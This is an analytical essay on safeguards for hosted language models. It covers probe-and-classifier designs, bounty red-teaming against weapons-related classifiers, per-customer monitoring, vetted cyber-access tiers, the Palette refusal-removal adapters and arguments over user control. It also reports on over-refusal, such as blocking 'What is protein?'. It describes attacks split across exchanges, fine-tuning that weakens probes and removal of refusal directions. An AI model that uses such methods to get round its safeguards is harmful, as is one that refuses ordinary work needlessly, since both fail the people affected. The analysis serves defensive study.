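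The older design had an input classifier that saw only the prompt and an output classifier that saw only the answer. Testers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on their own. The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the two together.

Reading every exchange this way is expensive, so the final version works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations the model has already computed:

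chance of harm = σ(W · activations + b)

Training sets the weights W and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens, so one odd word won't trigger an alarm. It adds almost nothing to the cost and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

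final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose a chemistry teacher's question gets a worrying 2 from the probe and a reassuring −3 from the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the score is below the threshold, so the teacher would get an answer.

To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to attack four versions of the system with prompts. The attackers had to find a single method that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table also shows the cost of each system relative to the oldest and the share of ordinary traffic it refused.

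| System | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest gain. Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests, or from 3,800 to 500 per million, but most of that improvement didn't come from the new design. Anthropic's updated version of the old design had already reached 0.073 percent. These rates include correct refusals, so false alarms under the new system make up at most 0.05 percent of traffic.

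The evidence on robustness is weaker. One weakness in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the oldest system's measured rate of 0.019. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty program did find such methods for the version with two exchange classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The tests covered only one family of dangers, so they don't show how well a classifier would detect others, such as fraud.

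### What happens to a classifier when the model changes

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change a separate classifier, because the classifier has its own weights on the provider's server. This protection lasts only while the provider runs the model, since anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without the classifier.

A probe is less independent because fine-tuning and steering alter the activations it reads, even though the customer cannot alter the probe itself. This could matter because Cao and colleagues' old probes did much worse just before the answer in models whose refusals had weakened. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on the model they had trained it for, so its reliability on customized models is unknown. A provider could retrain the probe for each customized model or send all of that model's traffic to the separate classifier. The second option would give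 the classifier about 18 times as much of that model's traffic to read, since it normally gets only 5.5 percent.

### Choosing how many harmless requests to block

A low false-alarm rate is partly the provider's choice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, because a bypass that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only low-risk material. Early company data reported by Tech Jacks Solutions showed blocked requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with 0.05 percent of requests, because a session may contain many requests and the classifiers covered other subjects.

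The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost everything at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguard, which passes the request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules in August with expert advice and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85 percent. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

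By contrast, Anthropic tightened its safeguards in cybersecurity. The export controls had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

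### Monitoring across many requests

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is carrying out an attack and makes ten requests, each three times as common in attacks as in ordinary work. After one such request the odds of an attack are still only about 3 in 10,000. If the requests count as independent evidence, all ten together give odds of

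3¹⁰ / 10,000 = 59,049 / 10,000 = 5.9

or about six to one in favor of an attack. To see this, a provider has to keep the earlier requests.

For this reason, Anthropic began storing business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries found that hard to accept. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the solution Anthropic designed with more than 100 of them. The prompts and answers are kept in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and alert the customer if they find any.

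The service entered public beta in November 2026. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each alert, called a Safety Case, contains neither prompts nor answers. When the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring. The customer's security team investigates each alert, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations.

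This avoids much of the privacy intrusion involved in auditing customers' data. A bank whose employee has lost a password, or whose AI agent has started breaking into other systems, will want the alert and act on it. The arrangement offers less protection if the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker, so Anthropic still has to choose carefully which organizations may use it.

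### Relaxation chosen by the provider

Customers often want deep control over a model because it refuses something they need. Instead of giving them that control, a provider can relax particular safeguards for customers it has checked.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and at first gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. For Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block all "prohibited" uses, such as writing ransomware, and to allow "benign" ones, such as debugging or analyzing logs. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other models can already find, and the classifiers' safety margin blocks a large fraction of it. "High-risk dual use" covers penetration testing and writing exploits, which security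 professionals do daily. Fable 5 blocks these too, until Anthropic can better limit them to "known good actors".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) listed three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with classifiers that refused less, for work such as analyzing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive, for tasks such as authorized penetration testing. Verified defenders had to secure their accounts against phishing, and the safeguards still blocked activities such as credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. Approved users could not resell their access or pass it on.

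In August, OpenAI reorganized its Daybreak program for defenders into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), Daybreak Blue gives customers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI figures reported in UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent of requests involving advanced offensive techniques, compared with 2 percent for Daybreak Blue and 1.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

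The last two figures differ only slightly, so if Blue really removes the outer filters, the model's own training produced nearly all the refusals on these requests. A provider that wants to help penetration testers may therefore have to change the model as well as the filters around it. That is riskier, and The Next Web quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks. Since September 1, every individual Daybreak account has needed a hardware security key.

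OpenAI released a stronger specialized model in November, introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Customers in the Red tier need separate approval to use it.

These tiers do well on the four tests because there are only a few configurations, the provider can test each one, some safeguards stay in place, and the provider can close an account. A tier is, in effect, a preset with an identity check. That check cannot establish whether a penetration tester has permission to attack a particular server, so the provider also needs to know which systems the customer is targeting.

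### Palette: relaxing refusals in one area

A chemist who needs a model to refuse fewer requests about toxic compounds does not need it to refuse fewer about biology or fraud. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) proposes a method that relaxes refusals only in areas the provider has authorized. The method uses the refusal direction, but stores the change in a small LoRA adapter instead of steering the model at every request.

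The provider collects requests from the authorized area, harmful requests from other areas and harmless requests. It computes several candidate directions and tests what happens when it removes each from the model's activations. The candidates get a score:

control score = α × A − (1 − α) × D

A is the average probability that the model doesn't open with a refusal on authorized requests, D is the same probability for harmful requests from other areas, and α sets how much each counts. With α at 0.5, a direction that gives A = 0.9 and D = 0.5 scores 0.2. One that gives A = 0.8 and D = 0.1 scores 0.35, so the provider would prefer it even though the model refuses slightly more authorized requests. The search also favors directions that barely change the answers to harmless requests.

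The provider then trains an adapter for one block of the model to produce

target activation = h − yλr

where h is the original activation, r the chosen direction and λ the strength. The label y is 1 for authorized requests and 0 for all others. The adapter thus has to learn when to suppress a refusal as well as how. Training concentrates on harmful requests from other areas that a trial run had wrongly begun to unlock.

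Tan and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with expert-level questions about chemical, biological and computer security, and general harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of each that the model refused. CAST is an earlier method that steers the model only when a request meets a set condition.

| Authorized area and method | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
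| None (original model) | 96.4 | 93.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Chemistry, CAST | 22.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 79.1 |
| Chemistry, Palette | 7.2 | 75.2 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Biology, CAST | 34.8 | 35.9 | 41.0 | 73.9 |
| Biology, Palette | 87.7 | 10.1 | 97.5 | 95.4 |

Palette is far more selective than CAST, but authorizing one subject can also weaken refusals in neighboring ones. After the researchers authorized chemistry, refusals in biology fell from 93.3 to 75.2 percent, which means the number of biology questions the model did not refuse nearly quadrupled. A provider that had checked only the customer's credentials in chemistry would also have given that customer much more access to biology.

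The leak looks smaller when measured by correct answers. With refusals counted as wrong, the model's accuracy in authorized areas rose from 1–5 percent to 45–66 percent. In the other areas, it averaged 7 percent with Palette and 41 percent with CAST. Many of the extra answers outside the authorized area were therefore probably wrong, although a stronger model might get more of them right.

A provider can add two adapters together for a customer with two authorizations. When Tan and colleagues did this for hate speech and disinformation, refusals fell to 6.6 and 12.2 percent in those areas and changed little in others. Ten areas therefore need only ten trained adapters, but they allow 1,023 combinations, which still need testing because closely related areas may interfere with each other.

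The adapters stay on the provider's servers, where the provider can inspect or remove them, so Palette meets the third and fourth tests. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has already verified the customer, and they accept that verification is hard. Leaks also got worse when they left a closely related subject out of the training examples, so a provider has to anticipate which subjects are closely related to the authorized one.

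### Should providers offer only shallow controls?

One position is that providers should offer only presets, prompts and a few sampling settings. A customer can weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary data or using a harmless-looking steering feature, and never find out. Tests miss some of the damage, and audits miss many deliberate attacks. Prompts have also become a better substitute for fine-tuning, and OpenAI gave improved instruction-following as a reason for closing fine-tuning. If most customers can get what they want from a prompt, there is little to gain from offering a control that nobody can fully check.

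Offering only shallow controls hurts customers whom prompts cannot help, such as a university working with a language the model handles poorly. OpenAI's phase-out will provide some evidence of how many such customers there are. The case for shallow controls will get stronger if former customers match their fine-tuned models' results with prompts in 2027. It would get weaker if a provider fine-tuned models on several hundred real customers' datasets, applied the available repairs and showed that even the worst resulting model was no more harmful than the original.

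### Should vetted users get more?

Supporters of vetted access point to the people whom refusals hurt. For example, a hospital's security team needs to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and a model that refuses to help leaves the flaw in place. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) that defenders have a limited time to use advanced AI before similar offensive abilities become widely available. Vetting lets them start now, and monitoring gives the provider a chance to detect and stop misuse.

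Providers disagree about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, while OpenAI was opening its cyber tools to a wider range of verified users. But OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

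Z.ai's objection that vetting leaves out small teams and volunteers applies here too. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, adds that the large companies with access depend on those volunteers' software. OpenAI gives selected maintainers of critical projects access to a security tool. This helps, but the company still decides which projects count as critical.

Providers could settle much of this by publishing figures on misuse and on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If vetted accounts were misused about as often as ordinary ones, whether by their owners or by thieves, the identity checks would be adding little. The case for vetted access would be much stronger if defenders who had it fixed serious flaws sooner than those who didn't, including in software that volunteers maintain.

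### Should users decide for themselves?

The third position is that people should control the models they use, because refusals are often wrong and open-weight models exist anyway. In Fable 5's first months, for example, retraining the biology classifier removed most of the earlier fallbacks, which suggests that they had protected nobody. Anthropic also at first hid a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models. It later made the safeguard visible to users and told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff".

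Blocking an ability that everyone already has achieves even less. When Anthropic examined the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tested could also write the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses follows the same principle, giving the lowest rating to a bypass that offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools. The company uses the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. A model would have been dangerous if it had found the flaw before anyone else, but finding it today adds nothing. By this reasoning, a restriction loses its value as other models gain the same ability.

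But the argument covers only what open models can already do, so it does not justify removing safeguards from a hosted model that is much more capable. It is also weak when the harm falls on someone who had no say, such as a woman whose face a stranger has trained an adapter on. People who accept the argument for debugging and biology homework can consistently reject it in these cases.

The most useful evidence would come from giving the same dangerous tasks to a hosted model without safeguards and to the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. The close results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on exploit writing favor user control for abilities at that level. A large gap on a newer model would count against user control. So would a serious attack that investigators traced to a model with its refusals removed, if the attackers could not have carried it out with an ordinary model.
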